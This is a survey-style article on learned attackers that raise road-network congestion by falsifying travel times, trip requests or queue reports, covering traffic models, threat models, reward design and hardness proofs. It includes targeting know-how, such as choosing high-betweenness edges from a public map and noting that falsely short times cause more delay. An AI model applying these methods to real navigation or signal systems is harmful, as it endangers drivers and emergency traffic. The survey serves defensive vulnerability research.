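# Learned attackers that disrupt road traffic by perturbing the edges of the road network

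## How road traffic, route guidance and learning agents are modelled

In research on road network security, a learned attacker is a program that researchers train to slow traffic by trial and error in a simulated city. The program acts on a limited set of road segments. It may make a clear street look congested to navigation services, so that drivers take needless detours, or it may reduce the number of vehicles a street can actually carry. Researchers build these programs to find out how much damage an attack could do and to test defences. The work combines transport engineering, which has had a mathematical theory of route choice since the 1950s, with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program uses a numerical score to improve its behaviour over repeated trials.

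In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Assessing False-Data Injection Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2024), Eghtesad, Li and colleagues trained attackers that add false minutes to the travel times drivers see. Most parts of their model are standard in transport engineering.

### The road network as a graph

A road model represents the network as a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) connected by lines (edges). Each node is an intersection, and each edge is one direction of a road segment between two intersections, so a two-way street counts as two edges. Transport engineers often call an edge a "link". Every edge has four numbers: its free-flow time (how long it takes to cross when the road is empty), its capacity, and two parameters that set how sharply crowding slows traffic.

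The demand for travel is a list of trips, each with an origin node, a destination node and a number of vehicles. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025), a graduate textbook, describes how planners arrive at such lists by estimating, in order, how many trips people make, where they go, whether they drive or take the bus, and which roads they use. Eghtesad and colleagues take the first three answers as fixed and simulate only the fourth. Travellers in their model do not respond to a jam by staying at home, leaving later or catching a train.

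### Travel time on a crowded edge

To turn crowding into delay, most models use the Bureau of Public Roads function:

travel time = free-flow time × (1 + b × (n/c)^p)

Here n is the number of vehicles, c is the capacity, and b and p are the two congestion parameters. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026) cites a 1964 manual of the US Bureau of Public Roads for this function. According to Boyles and colleagues, it is the most popular function of its kind, usually with b = 0.15 and p = 4. With those values, an edge that takes ten minutes to cross when empty behaves as follows.

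| Vehicles relative to capacity (n/c) | Multiple of free-flow time | Time to cross | Delay one more vehicle causes all the others together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 10.1 min | 0.4 min |
| 1.0 | 1.15 | 11.5 min | 6.0 min |
| 1.5 | 1.76 | 17.6 min | 30.4 min |

Because of the fourth power, travel time on the edge barely changes up to half its capacity and then rises fast. The last column follows from the slope of the function. One more vehicle slightly lengthens every other crossing, and these increases add up to free-flow time × b × p × (n/c)^p. A driver who detours onto the edge at one and a half times capacity spends 17.6 minutes there and adds half an hour to the other drivers' combined travel time. An attacker who can move vehicles from roads with spare capacity onto roads that are already full therefore causes far more delay than the detours alone would.

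The function is crude, as Boyles and colleagues acknowledge. The flow past a point on a road cannot exceed the road's capacity, so a ratio of 1.5 describes demand for the edge rather than flow along it. On a real motorway, the queue forms upstream of the bottleneck and can fill a whole road and block the one behind it, whereas the formula puts all the delay on the overloaded edge. The attack models add another imprecision. Eghtesad and colleagues divide a count by a rate, because they set n to the number of vehicles on the edge at that moment, while their capacity is a rate of flow. Comparisons between two attacks inside such a model are probably more reliable than the minutes of delay it produces.

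### User equilibrium and total travel time

User equilibrium, or Wardrop equilibrium, is the classical model of which routes drivers take, given the travel-time function. It is a traffic pattern in which no driver can save time by switching routes while everyone else keeps theirs. All routes in use between the same origin and destination then take equally long, and no unused route is faster.

*Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (Bittihn and Schadschneider, 2020) gives a small example in which six cars can choose between two routes. Each route has one road that takes 10n minutes with n cars on it and another that takes 50 + n minutes. With three cars on each route, everyone needs 30 + 53 = 83 minutes. A driver who switches becomes the fourth car on the other route and needs 40 + 54 = 94 minutes, so nobody switches. The definition makes the strong assumption that drivers care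 only about time and know exactly how long every route takes.

Total travel time is the sum of all vehicles' travel times, in this case 6 × 83 = 498 minutes. Research on attacks usually measures damage this way. Road agencies record the same quantity as vehicle-hours travelled. In its guidance on *Active Transportation and Demand Management*, the US Federal Highway Administration calculates vehicle-hours of delay by subtracting from this total the time the same travel would take at free-flow speed.

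User equilibrium does not in general minimise total travel time, so an attack can reduce the total by accident. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between a wide road that always takes 20 minutes and a narrow road that takes x/50 minutes when x drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so at equilibrium all 1,000 drivers use it and take 20 minutes each, for a total of 20,000 minutes. If half of them took the wide road, the other half would need only 10 minutes each and the total would fall to 15,000. An attacker who falsely adds 10 minutes to the reported time of the narrow road causes exactly this split, because drivers spread out until x/50 + 10 = 20, and it is the split that minimises total travel time. A false delay of 20 minutes or more sends everyone to the wide road and returns the total to 20,000. In this network, no false delay on either road can raise the total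 above 20,000.

A badly chosen attack can reduce total travel time, and not only in toy examples. Eghtesad and colleagues saw this in their 2024 simulations, and it happens because the attack takes vehicles off roads that are normally congested. (Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone slower, has the same cause.) So an attacker can expect to do damage only if the false delays fall on the right edges, and the main difficulty is finding them.

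### The loop between guidance and traffic

People choose routes based on congestion, which in turn depends on the routes they choose. Classical models solve directly for the user equilibrium, a pattern in which route choices and congestion are consistent with each other. The learned attackers mostly work in simulations that instead update route choices and congestion step by step.

In the 2024 model, a vehicle at an intersection picks the shortest path to its destination based on observed travel times, which are the ones route guidance reports. It enters the first edge of that path, stays there for the real travel time, and chooses again at the next intersection. An attacker who adds false delays changes only the observed times, but vehicles that respond to them crowd other edges and increase the real travel times there. Route guidance then reports this real congestion too, so after a few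 steps the false delays are hard to tell from the real ones.

This simulation simplifies traffic by starting all trips at step zero and moving vehicles with the same origin and destination as one block, so the city fills at once and then drains. Its drivers also rely on current travel times, whereas drivers in the dynamic user equilibrium that Boyles and colleagues describe anticipate how traffic will change along the way. The simulated traffic may therefore be some distance from equilibrium before any attack begins.

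Eghtesad and colleagues' 2026 model relaxes the assumption that all drivers obey an app, since real drivers do not. A vehicle picks each way onward with a probability proportional to e^(−θC), where C is the expected time to the destination and θ measures how closely drivers follow the times they see. If one way takes 10 minutes, the other takes 12, and θ is 0.5 per minute, 73% of drivers take the faster way. If an attacker adds four false minutes to that way's reported time, only 27% take it. When θ is zero, drivers ignore the reported times, so false reports do not affect their choices.

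Guidance can upset traffic without any attacker. Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks*, studied parallel routes between one origin and one destination, with traffic and route choices changing at the same pace. They point out that raw delay information can amplify fluctuations or even destabilise the network. Their own result is a condition that guarantees a steady, uncongested flow returns after a small disturbance, provided such a flow exists to begin with:

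ℓ × λ × η < 2μ

The left side is the product of how steeply the reported signal rises with crowding (ℓ), how much traffic enters (λ) and how strongly drivers respond (η). On the right, μ measures how readily a road's outflow grows as it fills. Traffic that violates the condition may still be stable, but the proof doesn't cover it. Heavy demand and drivers who respond strongly bring traffic closer to violating the condition, and a false report has little effect without them.

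### Reinforcement learning on a road network

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts on an environment, which here is the simulated road network. At every time step the agent receives the state, which consists of where the vehicles are, where they are heading and how crowded each edge is. It then chooses an action, which in the 2024 model is a number of false minutes for each edge. The simulator moves the traffic forward one step and returns a reward. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, turns states into actions, and training adjusts it to collect as much reward as possible.

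The reward in these studies is the number of vehicles still travelling. That looks like a strange thing to count, but it adds up to the right total. A vehicle that arrives after 12 steps contributes 1 to the reward in each of those steps, 12 altogether, so the rewards of a whole run sum to total travel time. Designers then usually weight the sum with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

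With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a vehicle still on the road 100 steps from now counts 0.37 times as much as one on the road now. Discounting makes learning more manageable, but it also makes the attacker favour early delay.

In many methods, a second neural network estimates an action's value, which is the total discounted reward that will follow from it. Suppose the network estimates an action's value at 9,000. After the simulator carries out the action, 500 vehicles are still travelling, which gives a reward of 500, and the network estimates the value of the best action in the next state at 9,000 as well. A better estimate for the first action is then 500 + 0.99 × 9,000 = 9,410, and training moves the network's estimate towards that figure. Over many thousands of such corrections, the estimates for early actions come to reflect their later consequences. The policy shifts towards the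 actions with higher estimates.

This suits the attacker's task, which is a sequence of decisions. A false delay at 8:00 puts vehicles on another street at 8:05, and the crowding there determines which edge is worth falsifying next. An attacker who fixed the whole plan in advance could not respond to how traffic turned out. Searching all the plans is also infeasible, because choosing just one of 76 edges at each of ten steps allows more than 6 × 10^18 sequences.

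The method is not guaranteed to find the best attack, so the damage a trained attacker does is only a lower bound on what is possible in the simulator. Training also fits the policy to that simulator, including any errors in the travel-time function. It takes too many trial runs to carry out on the streets of a real city.

### The Sioux Falls network

Much of this research uses the Sioux Falls network, a small road network named after a city in South Dakota. It has 24 nodes, 76 edges and trips between 552 pairs of origin and destination. Zhang, LaRock and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Sioux Falls Network*, trace it to a 1973 publication by Edward Morlok and co-workers. Its use spread after Larry LeBlanc and others tested an algorithm for computing equilibrium on it in 1975. The network was small enough for the computers of the day and came with complete data, so later researchers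 could run their own methods on the same problem. *From Outcomes to Components* (2026), a study of how to evaluate repairs that language models propose, still uses it as a testbed.

Small networks are still more practical because a learning attacker needs so many runs. In the 2026 experiments of Eghtesad and colleagues, training ran at 879 steps per second on a toy grid of 6 nodes and 16 edges, and at 198 on the Sioux Falls network. They attribute the difference to the computation needed to simulate the vehicles.

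The Sioux Falls network was not meant to represent the actual city. Hillel Bar-Gera, who ran the data site *Transportation Network Test Problems* until 2016, posted a warning that it is not realistic and recommended it for debugging code. The trip numbers in that dataset are a tenth of the original daily figures, which makes them roughly hourly. Bar-Gera back-calculated the capacities from the 1975 paper by assuming b = 0.15. Several versions exist with slightly different travel times, so two studies of Sioux Falls may not have used exactly the same network.

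Zhang and colleagues compared the Sioux Falls network with the road graph of a real city, Jinan in China. They built the Jinan graph from vehicle trajectories, and it has 5,843 nodes and 13,119 edges. The shortest path between two nodes averages 3 edges in Sioux Falls and 38 in Jinan, so a simulated driver in Sioux Falls passes only a few intersections where false information could change the route. Each edge also matters more in Sioux Falls. An attacker who controls five edges there controls 6.6% of the network, a share that no one could plausibly control in a large city. Percentages of added delay from Sioux Falls should therefore not be applied to large cities.

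The Transportation Networks for Research Core Team, which maintains the data today, lists a network for Anaheim, California, with 914 edges, twelve times as many as Sioux Falls, and one for Chicago with 2,950. Eghtesad and colleagues considered networks of that size too large for a single learning agent that must set a number for every edge, so they designed their attacker as a team of agents. The Chicago network with 2,950 edges is itself a simplified version of a detailed one with 39,018.

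## What the attacker can change, know and want

Every study of attacks on road traffic assumes a threat model, which specifies what the attacker can change and by how much, what the attacker knows, and what the attacker wants. These assumptions largely determine how much damage a study finds, so comparing damage figures from two studies is of little use without first comparing their threat models.

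In the work of Eghtesad and colleagues, attackers add false minutes to an edge's observed travel time so that drivers avoid it. *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (Ka and Ukkusuri, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which falsely short times attract drivers. *Vulnerability assessment of large-scale urban road network under emerging disinformation attacks* (Meng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests both approaches on a model of San Francisco. In *Identifying Vulnerabilities in Road Networks with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pung (2022) trained an attacker that makes a few edges look impassable.

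Other attackers falsify trip requests or queue lengths instead of reported travel times. *PRADA* (Yang, Lei and Zhu, 2024) considers fake trip requests, which make a navigation service expect traffic that never appears. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) considers an attacker that exaggerates queues at a junction where a learned controller sets the signals according to the queues that vehicles report.

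| Threat model | What the attacker changes | Budget | Information | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eghtesad and colleagues, 2024 | Adds false minutes to edges | Fixed sum of false minutes at each time step | Road network, all trips, all vehicle positions | Greatest total travel time, with later delay discounted |
| Eghtesad and colleagues, 2026 | Adds false minutes to edges | None, but detection ends the attack | Road network, all trips, all vehicle positions | Greatest total travel time |
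| Ka and Ukkusuri | Shortens the displayed time of routes through target edges | Ten target edges | Public map of the network | None (a fixed attack, not an optimised one) |
| Meng and colleagues | Raises or lowers the observed time of edges | 1, 5 or 10 edges, and a range of allowed values | Map and usual traffic on every edge | None (targets come from rankings of edges) |
| Pung | Makes edges look impassable | 2 to 5 edges | Seven figures for each edge | Most vehicles above the undisturbed number |
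| Yang and colleagues | Adds fake trip requests | As few fake trips as possible | Genuine demand and the service's routing rule | A set number of genuine vehicles on one road |
| Saleh and colleagues | Inflates reported queues | 4, 10 or 20 false vehicles per lane in each report | One approach road and the current signal phase | General disruption, or green time for the attacker's own road |

### What the attacker changes

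In the models of Eghtesad and colleagues, the observed travel time of an edge is its real travel time plus the perturbation. The 2024 model formally allows negative perturbations, but the neural network that produces the perturbations can only output positive numbers. These attackers can therefore push vehicles away from an edge but cannot directly pull them towards one.

That restriction may matter a lot. Meng and colleagues ranked the edges of San Francisco in seven ways and falsified the travel times of the top ten in each ranking. Lowering the observed times to the free-flow time raised total travel time by 3.25% on average, whereas raising them to one and a half times the normal value added only 0.2%. A plausible reason is that the top edges are mostly busy ones. A falsely short time sends more vehicles onto a crowded road, where each adds the most delay, while a falsely long time relieves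 the crowded road, which offsets some of the delay from detours.

The comparison is not quite even, however, because a heavily congested edge has a free-flow time far below its normal one, so the false reductions may have been larger than the false increases. Meng and colleagues also kept the false time constant, so drivers in their model are told the road is empty no matter how many of them arrive. A live service with other sources of data would probably not make that error for long. When they changed the times by only 10%, neither increases nor reductions had a noticeable effect.

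Ka and Ukkusuri use a stronger perturbation than the phrase "ten edges" suggests. If a route crosses at least one target edge, guidance shows

displayed time = real time × (1 − g)

where g is an intensity between 0 and 1. With g at 0.3, a 40-minute route that spends a single minute on a target edge appears to take 28 minutes. An attacker who could falsify only that edge could hide at most one minute. In Sioux Falls the ten target edges lie on 62% of the routes in the model, compared with 23% in the larger network of Anaheim. Ka and Ukkusuri call their attack a "stylized upper-bound stressor", which seems fair, since at g = 1 every affected route appears to take no time at all.

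In Pung's model, the false delay is so long that no vehicle enters the edge. All vehicles are connected and automated, meaning that they drive themselves and exchange data with the road system, and they always follow the shortest path according to the travel times they receive. False data therefore has the same effect on traffic as a barrier across the road. The effect would differ with human drivers, because some would ignore the warning and find the road open.

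A false queue report acts on the signal controller, so it doesn't need to fool drivers. The controller gives more green time to the road with the imaginary queue, which lowers the real capacity of neighbouring edges because fewer vehicles per hour can cross from them. Such attacks are unlikely to cause crashes directly. According to *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2018), most signal hardware has failsafes that rule out dangerous combinations of lights, so the main harm is congestion.

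Yang and colleagues' fake trips also affect edges. The service expects the extra vehicles to crowd certain roads, so it calculates longer travel times there and sends real drivers elsewhere. A group of fake trips raises the expected times of all the edges on its route together, which makes the false travel times more consistent with each other than those from an isolated jam would be.

### The perturbation budget

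Without some limit, an attacker could report every road as blocked, and the simulation would say nothing about which roads are vulnerable. The perturbation budget sets this limit. In the 2024 model of Eghtesad and colleagues it applies to the sum of the false minutes. If aₑᵗ is the perturbation of edge e at time step t, then on the 76 edges of Sioux Falls

|a₁ᵗ| + |a₂ᵗ| + … + |a₇₆ᵗ| ≤ B at every step t

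With a budget B of 30 minutes, for example, the attacker could put all 30 on one edge or about 24 seconds on each of the 76. The constraint applies to each step separately, so the attacker cannot save unused minutes for the worst moment of the rush hour. A long attack needs no larger budget than a short one, because the full 30 minutes are available again at each step.

Eghtesad and colleagues first write the constraint as above, with "at most", but their optimisation problem then requires the sum to equal B, and the neural network enforces this by scaling its outputs. The attacker must therefore use the whole budget at every step, even when using less would do more damage. In the earlier example of 1,000 drivers with a wide and a narrow road, no false delay can raise total travel time. An attacker allowed at most 10 false minutes could do nothing, but one who must use all 10 has to put them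 on the wide road, where they change nothing, because on the narrow road they would cut total travel time by a quarter.

An attacker with an "at most" budget has every option of one who must spend the whole budget, plus the option to spend less. The damage in the 2024 simulations may therefore understate what the stated budget allows. The difference is probably small on a network with 76 edges, since the attacker can usually put spare minutes on edges that few vehicles want to use.

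Pung limits the number of edges instead, because people who physically block roads have limited resources and people who falsify data must keep to a few roads to escape detection. The network is that of Davis, California, and has 625 candidate edges, so there are about 780 billion ways to choose five. Pung's attacker closes the five one at a time, at fixed intervals, so each choice is among at most 625 edges and can take into account how traffic reacted to the earlier closures. Each edge stays closed until the end of the run.

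*Attacking Shortest Paths by Cutting Edges* (2022) gives every edge its own removal cost and limits the total, so a motorway can cost more to remove than a side street. If every edge costs 1, this limit becomes a cap on the number of edges. Meng and colleagues limit both the number of edges changed and the size of each change. Their attacker changes up to ten edges, about 0.12% of the ordinary road segments in the San Francisco model, and keeps each false travel time between the free-flow time and one and a half times the normal value.

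In Saleh and colleagues' junction model, the attacker can add up to 20 imaginary vehicles per lane in each report, or 40 on a two-lane approach road, but cannot delete real vehicles or alter reports from other roads. The controller makes a decision every ten seconds, and the attacker can add the full number each time. How many false vehicles a real attacker could sustain depends on how the junction checks who is reporting, which the model does not specify.

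Yang and colleagues turn the problem round. Their attacker wants a certain number of genuine vehicles on a target road and looks for the smallest number of fake trips that achieves it:

minimise the number of fake trips, subject to (genuine vehicles on the target road) ≥ (desired number)

The answer is the number of fake trips the attack needs, instead of the amount of damage it does. This is useful to a defender, who can ask whether the service would notice that many. Some goals are impossible with any number of fake trips, because the attacker can never direct more genuine vehicles to the road than there are in the network.

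In their 2026 model, Eghtesad and colleagues dropped the budget. They argue that it is unnecessary because larger perturbations are easier to detect, so a rational attacker will limit them anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack adds 100 vehicle-hours per step and has a 5% chance of detection at each step. It lasts 20 steps on average and does 2,000 vehicle-hours of damage. If doubling the false minutes doubles the damage per step but raises the chance of detection to 20%, the attack lasts only 5 steps on average and does 1,000 vehicle-hours of damage, so the attacker does better with the smaller perturbation.

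The argument depends on the model including a good detector. Without one, the 2026 attacker can falsify all the edges at once by any amount, and only the length of the simulation limits the damage. Detection risk also doesn't account for the resources an attack requires. Falsifying fifty roads presumably takes more devices or more stolen access than falsifying one, but the model adds no penalty for these extra resources.

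### What the attacker knows

Eghtesad and colleagues give both of their attackers access to the whole simulation, including the origin and destination of every trip and the position of every vehicle. In the 2024 model, the neural network receives five numbers for each edge, such as how many of the vehicles currently at intersections have that edge on their shortest path. The 2026 version adds the edge's capacity and free-flow time. Pung's attacker receives seven numbers, including the current queue, the speed limit and the number of vehicles with the edge still ahead on their route. No outsider could observe all this in a real city. Even a navigation company would know only its own users' destinations.

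Eghtesad and colleagues assume the attacker has full information because they want defences that hold regardless of what the attacker knows. A well-informed attacker can always ignore the extra information and copy a poorly informed one, so the best attack with full information does at least as much damage as the best attack with less. A defence that limits the damage of the best-informed attacker therefore limits the damage of all the others. It also still works if information leaks, which is a concern because, according to Yang and colleagues, the possible attackers include employees and contractors of the navigation service.

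Assuming that the attacker has full information makes the results less realistic. The damage under full information is an upper limit on what less informed attackers could do, not a forecast, and it is a valid limit only if training has found something close to the best attack, which cannot be guaranteed. A defender who prepares only for a fully informed attacker might also guard the wrong roads, because a real attacker may pick targets from a public map.

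Such a map may be enough to choose effective targets. Ka and Ukkusuri chose their ten target edges by betweenness, which measures how many shortest paths run through an edge and can be calculated from the network's layout alone. With displayed travel times cut by 30% and drivers who never lose trust, total travel time in Sioux Falls rose by 6.2%. It rose by 7.4% when they used travel demand to choose the targets, although the two lists shared only two edges. Attacking randomly chosen edges had no effect. So the attacker needed to find important roads, but knowing drivers' trips added little. This was a fixed attack on a small network, and a learned attacker that reacts to traffic at every step might gain more from seeing the vehicles.

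An attacker may also need to know how the system responds to false data. Yang and colleagues distinguish strategic attackers, who can predict how the service turns demand into routes, from non-strategic ones, who change demand at random and watch what happens. *Vulnerability of Fixed-Time Control of Signalized Intersections to Cyber-Tampering* (2016) assumes an attacker who knows the network model and the signal-timing algorithm, and so can work out which signal timings false sensor readings will produce.

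A reinforcement-learning attacker doesn't need the rule in this form, because it can learn the consequences of its actions by trial and error, but it does need an environment to train in. In the 2024 experiments it trained and competed in the same simulator, with the number of vehicles varying by 5% from one run to the next. A real attacker would have to build such a simulator from outside, and every error in it would probably weaken the attack. Access to an accurate simulator is perhaps a stronger assumption than a full view of traffic, and the papers discuss it less.

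Saleh and colleagues assume an attacker that knows far less. Their signal controller receives 16 numbers, the queue length and waiting time for each of eight lanes. The attacker sees only the four for its own approach road, plus the signal's current phase. They compare their attack with seven earlier attacks on signals. Six of those did not need access to the controller's internal parameters, but all seven needed to see more than one approach road. At their junction, the narrow view weakened the attack only slightly. But their attacker can only report a longer queue, while an attacker on a road network must also choose among dozens or thousands of edges, so the finding may not carry over.

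### Total travel time as a reward

The 2024 attacker's whole problem can now be written down. Let Nₜ be the number of vehicles still travelling at step t. The attacker chooses the perturbations at every step so as to

maximise N₀ + γN₁ + γ²N₂ + γ³N₃ + …, subject to |a₁ᵗ| + … + |a₇₆ᵗ| = B at every step t

Without the discount factor γ, this sum is exactly total travel time, because each vehicle counts once for every step it spends on the road:

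N₀ + N₁ + N₂ + … = T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …

where T₁, T₂ and so on are the travel times of the individual vehicles. The left side is much more convenient for learning. The simulator knows Nₜ immediately at each step, whereas it knows a vehicle's travel time only after the vehicle has arrived.

With discounting, a vehicle that travels for T steps contributes

1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹ = (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

which can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99. Each further step of delay to the same vehicle therefore counts for less than the one before, and this can change which attack looks best. If two vehicles both arrive after 50 steps, total travel time is 100. If one arrives after 5 steps and the other after 110, it is 115. The discounted sums are 79.0 and 71.8, so the attacker would choose the attack that does less damage. Discounting favours moderate delays to many vehicles over very long delays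 to a few.

The distortion can be large. The 2024 attacker is a team of agents. One agent divides the budget among four districts with γ = 0.99, and the others place the false minutes within each district with γ = 0.9. For the district agents, a vehicle can contribute at most 10 in total, and a vehicle still travelling 50 steps from now has a weight of 0.5%. The text of the paper recommends a higher discount factor for the district agents than for the agent above them, but the table of settings lists a lower one. The district agents are also rewarded only for the number of vehicles in their own district, so a vehicle that moves to another district counts as a loss to the agent it leaves, even though it is still on the road.

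Eghtesad and colleagues (2026) define the attacker's goal as undiscounted total travel time. For training, they again convert this goal into a count of vehicles still travelling, and the learning algorithm again maximises a discounted sum.

Pung also counts vehicles, but only after each closure, so the rewards do not add up to total travel time. Each reward is based on the number of vehicles on the road minus the average number in 20 undisturbed runs. The final measurement has three times the weight of the earlier ones because it comes after all the edges have closed and their combined effect has had time to build up. Pung chose this reward to save computing time, since measuring travel times directly would have required running every simulation until the last vehicle finished its trip. In the test runs, the number of vehicles on the road correlated strongly with travel time.

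### Aims other than total delay

Total travel time counts every minute of every vehicle equally, so it poorly describes what many attackers want. An attacker may want to congest one part of a city and care little about the rest. *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks* (Waniek, Raman and colleagues, 2021) examines false messages that persuade drivers to avoid certain streets, and compares targets spread across a city with targets in a single neighbourhood. The effect of the concentrated attack stayed mostly around that neighbourhood and faded faster with distance. When 75% of drivers followed the false advice, traffic 100 metres from the targets rose by about 2,300 vehicles a day in the concentrated attack, compared with 5,300 when the targets were spread out.

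Yang and colleagues measure a local attack by the relative change in traffic on each road. In some of their simulations, such an attack achieved the attacker's goal on the target road but improved traffic overall, so a road authority that monitored only total travel time would miss it.

Eghtesad and colleagues consider delay to emergency vehicles the most serious harm, because a few minutes can be fatal. But the attacker's objective, total travel time, weights every vehicle's delay equally, so an ambulance that arrives ten minutes late counts as much as 600 cars that each arrive one second late. Training on this objective gives the attacker no extra reward for disrupting the roads around a hospital, so the simulations cannot show how long a deliberate attack could hold up an ambulance. The reward could instead count an ambulance as, say, a thousand cars, with no other change to the method.

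Other attackers want something for themselves. Yang and colleagues give the example of a restaurant owner who pays to have drivers directed past the door. At the junction studied by Saleh and colleagues, false queue reports can serve either a disruptive or a selfish attacker. The disruptive attacker tries to make the controller choose a different phase from the one it would have chosen with accurate reports, while the selfish attacker tries to get a green light for its own road. The selfish attacker may delay everyone else considerably, but only as a side effect.

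An attacker may also want to force traffic onto a chosen route. In *Attacking Shortest Paths by Cutting Edges*, the attacker does this by removing other edges. The paper considers three versions, in which all the shortest paths between two points must use a certain edge (such as a toll road), pass through a certain node or follow a complete path (such as one lined with surveillance points). In *Optimal Edge Weight Perturbations to Attack Shortest Paths* (2021), the attacker instead slows other edges and has a fixed total budget for the increases, much as in the 2024 model of Eghtesad and colleagues. Both papers assume that an edge's travel time does not depend on traffic. This is reasonable for misleading a single vehicle, but if thousands of vehicles took the chosen route, it would slow down and might no longer be the shortest.

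An attacker that tries to stay unnoticed usually has another aim as well, and researchers have modelled stealth in several ways. *Vulnerability of Fixed-Time Control of Signalized Intersections to Cyber-Tampering* allows the attacker only valid sensor readings, because any others would be easy to detect. *Noticeability Versus Impact in Traffic Signal Tampering* (2020) makes stealth a second objective, which the attacker has to balance against disruption. Ka and Ukkusuri consider whether drivers notice, since drivers keep trusting guidance that contains small errors. In the 2026 model by Eghtesad and colleagues, an alert ends the attack, so the attacker stays hidden only as long as doing so serves its aim. Their model therefore allows for an attacker who prefers to cause long delays quickly and accepts getting caught, which a fixed limit on the size of false values would rule out.

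## What theory proves about the worst attack

The damage a trained attacker does is a lower bound on the damage possible, and computing the worst attack exactly would give the maximum. For several versions of the problem, computer scientists have proved that no fast method always finds the worst attack, unless a widely believed conjecture is false. An attacker can still do plenty of damage without finding the worst attack, so these proofs don't show that road networks are safe.

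### Choosing the most disruptive streets

Waniek and colleagues consider an attacker who can take at most k streets out of use, by blocking them or by persuading every driver to avoid them. They measure traffic quality by the average of 1/T, where T is the time a trip takes. A 10-minute trip contributes 0.1, a 20-minute trip 0.05, and an impossible trip 0. The attacker wants to minimize this average.

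They prove that this problem is NP-complete. The class NP contains yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Here the question is whether removing some set of k streets lowers the average to a given value, and the computer can check a proposed set by deleting those streets and recalculating the trips. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a fast algorithm for this problem would provide a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Most experts believe that no such algorithm exists, but this conjecture, P ≠ NP, is unproved.

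The proof starts from a problem known to be hard, the minimum multiway cut, which is to decide whether removing k edges can separate all the nodes in a given set from each other. Waniek and colleagues place a trip in each direction between every two of these nodes and ask whether the attacker can reduce the average of 1/T to zero. The average is zero only if every trip is impossible, so the attacker succeeds exactly when the multiway cut exists. A fast method for solving every attack problem would therefore also solve every multiway cut problem quickly.

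Finding the worst attack is hard because of the number of possible combinations of edges, not because of congestion. Waniek and colleagues' Chicago network has about 235,000 edges, and there are about 10^47 ways to choose ten of them. They prove the theorem for a simple model, in which a trip takes one unit of time per edge, and for a detailed simulation in which cars can block each other. But in the second proof, every street has as many lanes as there are cars, so no car ever waits.

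The theorem rules out a fast algorithm that solves every case, but the cases an attacker faces may be easier. The hard cases in the proof require cutting off every trip, which false data cannot do because the roads stay open. Small problems can also be solved by brute force. In the simple model, a computer could try all 18.5 million ways to choose five of the 76 edges in Sioux Falls.

The proof also depends on the unusual measure of damage. If the attacker's goal were to maximise total travel time, cutting off one trip would make the total infinite, and a computer can quickly find the smallest set of edges that cuts off a trip. Maximising total travel time may still be hard for other reasons, but this proof does not show it.

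The theorem does not rule out finding a nearly optimal attack. Waniek and colleagues conclude that the attacker must settle for a simpler rule. The one they test lists the shortest path between every two nodes, targets the edge that lies on the most paths, crosses off those paths and repeats. Suppose the attacker has ten targets, and the best ten edges together lie on 1,000 paths. At each step, adding all ten of those edges would close the gap to 1,000, so at least one of them would close at least a tenth of it. The rule picks an edge that is at least as good, so the gap shrinks by at least 10% per step. After ten steps, the gap is at most 0.9^10, or 35%, of its original size, which means the rule has hit at least 650 paths.

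Attacking a path may not delay drivers much, since they may have a good detour. But in the Chicago simulation, the rule delayed more drivers than random targeting did.

Waniek and colleagues also study how to find the fewest streets an attacker must target to reach a set level of disruption. This problem is APX-hard, which means that fast algorithms cannot get arbitrarily close to the optimum in every case unless P = NP. The theorem does not rule out a fast algorithm that always comes within, say, 20% of the optimum, so it is weaker than their description of the problem as intractable even to approximate.

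Such a gap can be small. Separating three nodes by removing edges is also APX-hard, and *Attacking Shortest Paths by Cutting Edges* reports that the best factor a fast algorithm can guarantee for it is 12/11. If the best solution removes 11 edges, such an algorithm would remove at most 12. The gap for Waniek and colleagues' problem may be much larger, but APX-hardness alone does not show this.

The problem is also hard for defenders, because a road authority that wants to know the ten most damaging closures must do the same calculation as the attacker. A stress test that finds only mild damage does not prove that nothing worse is possible.

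### Network interdiction

These problems are related to an older field called network interdiction. In its basic form, one side removes edges and the other side then takes the best route through what is left. The side that removes edges is often the defender, for example a patrol that tries to stop someone from crossing a territory unseen. With fixed travel times and at most k removals, the problem is to

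choose the removed edges so as to maximise (the travel time of the fastest remaining route)

The remover has to anticipate how the traveller will respond. Suppose three routes take 10, 12 and 20 minutes, and the two faster ones share a bridge. Removing an edge that only the 10-minute route uses delays the traveller by 2 minutes, while removing the bridge delays them by 10.

*PATHATTACK* (Miller, Shafi and colleagues, 2021) describes several branches of this literature. One concerns the "most vital edge", the single edge whose removal most lengthens the shortest path between two nodes. This edge is easy to find, since a computer can try each edge in turn. Other work, dating back to at least 1995, treats interdiction as a game in which the traveller tries to stay hidden. More recent studies apply the same ideas to plans instead of roads. In these studies, a graph represents the steps of an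 attack, and a defender tries to block them.

### Forcing traffic onto a chosen route

Miller and colleagues study the attacker who removes edges to force a traveller onto a chosen route. This attacker looks for the cheapest set of removals that makes the chosen route shorter than every other.

They prove that this problem is NP-complete as well, using the problem of separating three nodes. They connect the three nodes directly with new edges that are very long and too expensive to remove, and make one of these edges the chosen route. It is so long that it can become the shortest route only if the attacker separates all three nodes in the original network. *Attacking Shortest Paths by Cutting Edges* strengthens the result to APX-hardness, even when all edges have the same length and the same removal cost.

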